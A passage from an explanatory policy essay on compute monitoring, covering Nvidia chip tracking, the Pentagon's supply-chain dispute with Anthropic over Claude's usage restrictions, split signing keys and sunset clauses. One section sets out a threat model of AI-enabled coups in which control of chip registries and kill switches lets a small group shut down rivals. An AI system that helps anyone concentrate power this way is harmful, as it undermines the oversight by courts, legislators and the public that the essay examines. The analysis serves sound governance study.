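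The regulator's statement gave no technical evidence, and China had another reason to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips because it wanted its companies to buy domestic ones. Still, the tracking bill gave China a public reason for suspicion even though Congress had not passed it. A government that wants other countries to accept chip monitoring would do better to publish exactly what the monitoring can and cannot do before requiring it.

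Nvidia has since changed its position. It will require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its location software, which had been optional for them, though the software is not a kill switch.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also pressure their own companies. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which restricted the use of Claude by the Pentagon itself and by its contractors on Pentagon work.

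In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one. That designation relied on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude technology if someone might sabotage or manipulate it. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way.

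Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views on regulation. The majority disagreed, finding that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

The technology trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit's ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

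The Pentagon, like China with Nvidia, did not want to depend on a product that its maker could restrict. An army has good reason to avoid software that might refuse an order during an operation. But the majority's reading also lets the government use a law about sabotage and manipulation in a dispute over contract terms. A government could likewise use a broadly worded chip-monitoring law in disputes that its drafters never had in mind.

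### Could compute monitoring help someone seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Until now, anyone trying to seize power has needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials could refuse. If AI systems could do those people's work, a small group that controlled the best systems would need far fewer supporters.

Compute monitoring might help a leader suppress rivals. A leader with a complete chip registry would know which companies, universities and government agencies had enough compute to build rival systems. If the leader also controlled the licences the chips needed to run, they could shut down those rivals' chips and leave their own running. Exempting military data centres from monitoring would make this easier to hide.

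However, compute is already concentrated without such monitoring. Five American companies own most of it, and one of them could secretly train a system loyal to its chief executive. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to be more open about what their systems can do and how they use them. Monitoring could help expose a secret project, provided legislators, courts or other governments also saw the results.

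The risk of abuse depends heavily on whether the system only reports on chips or can also switch them off. Reports can protect the public when several independent bodies receive them, but the ability to switch chips off mostly helps whoever controls it. This argument is still largely theoretical, because nobody has yet used compute monitoring to seize power.

### Open designs, split keys and narrow records

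Publishing a monitoring system's design lets outsiders look for hidden functions, but they may still miss flaws, as PHP's public code showed. The factory may also depart from the design, so independent laboratories would need to take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with it.

Engineers can also split a signing key among several holders so that no one can issue commands alone. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of misusing its share in a given year and, separately, a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign when needed.

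| Signatures required | Chance that enough holders misuse their shares | Chance that too few can sign |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder's | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two | 1% | 19% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring any three of five key holders works well on both counts, but only if the holders act independently. Five agencies that answer to the same president might all obey the same improper order. The two agencies that were to hold the Clipper chip's keys both belonged to the executive branch.

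Collecting less data limits what intruders can steal. A location check, for example, needs a chip's identity and response time but not the customer's data. But inspectors may need old records to work out how many chips are missing. As a compromise, chip owners could keep the detailed records and give inspectors only a hash of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. Inspectors could later ask for a record and check it against its code. Someone who broke into the inspectorate's systems would find little of use, but inspectors would have to rely on owners not to lose or destroy their files.

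### Court review and expiry dates

Courts can limit how officials use a monitoring system, but the Anthropic case shows how slow and deferential they can be. The 2018 law lets an agency act before notifying the company if the matter is urgent, and allows challenges in only one court. That court took more than four months to rule after hearing the arguments, and accepted the Pentagon's judgement of the risk. A company whose chips had been switched off could fail in that time. Lawmakers could require a court order before anyone switches chips off, as they do for wiretaps. But that requirement would not stop a hacker, and no court has authority over both the United States and China.

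Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a power. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The legal provision behind the programme was due to expire in 2015, and Congress renewed it but ended the bulk collection. In 2020 Congress could not agree on another renewal, and the provision lapsed, along with its narrower uses in individual investigations.

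At each expiry date, legislators can correct a measure, but it may also lapse, even if only because they deadlock. The table shows how likely a measure is to survive 20 years, including a vote in the final year.

| Time between renewals | Survives 20 years if each renewal has a 90% chance | If each has an 80% chance | Average wait to correct a mistake at the next renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 35% | 11% | 1 year |
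| 5 years | 66% | 41% | 2.5 years |
| 10 years | 81% | 64% | 5 years |

Legislators can ease this conflict by setting different expiry rules for different parts of a system. Inspectors and chip records could continue until legislators voted to end them, while the power to switch chips off could expire every two years unless they renewed it. A deadlock would then end the most dangerous power but keep the inspectors and records.

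The switch would stay in the chip after the law expired, though, and a later government could pass a new law to use it again. Designers could make chips that ignored licence requirements after a fixed date, such as 2035. That would protect owners from later governments, but it would also free old chips from control after better algorithms had made each one far more useful.
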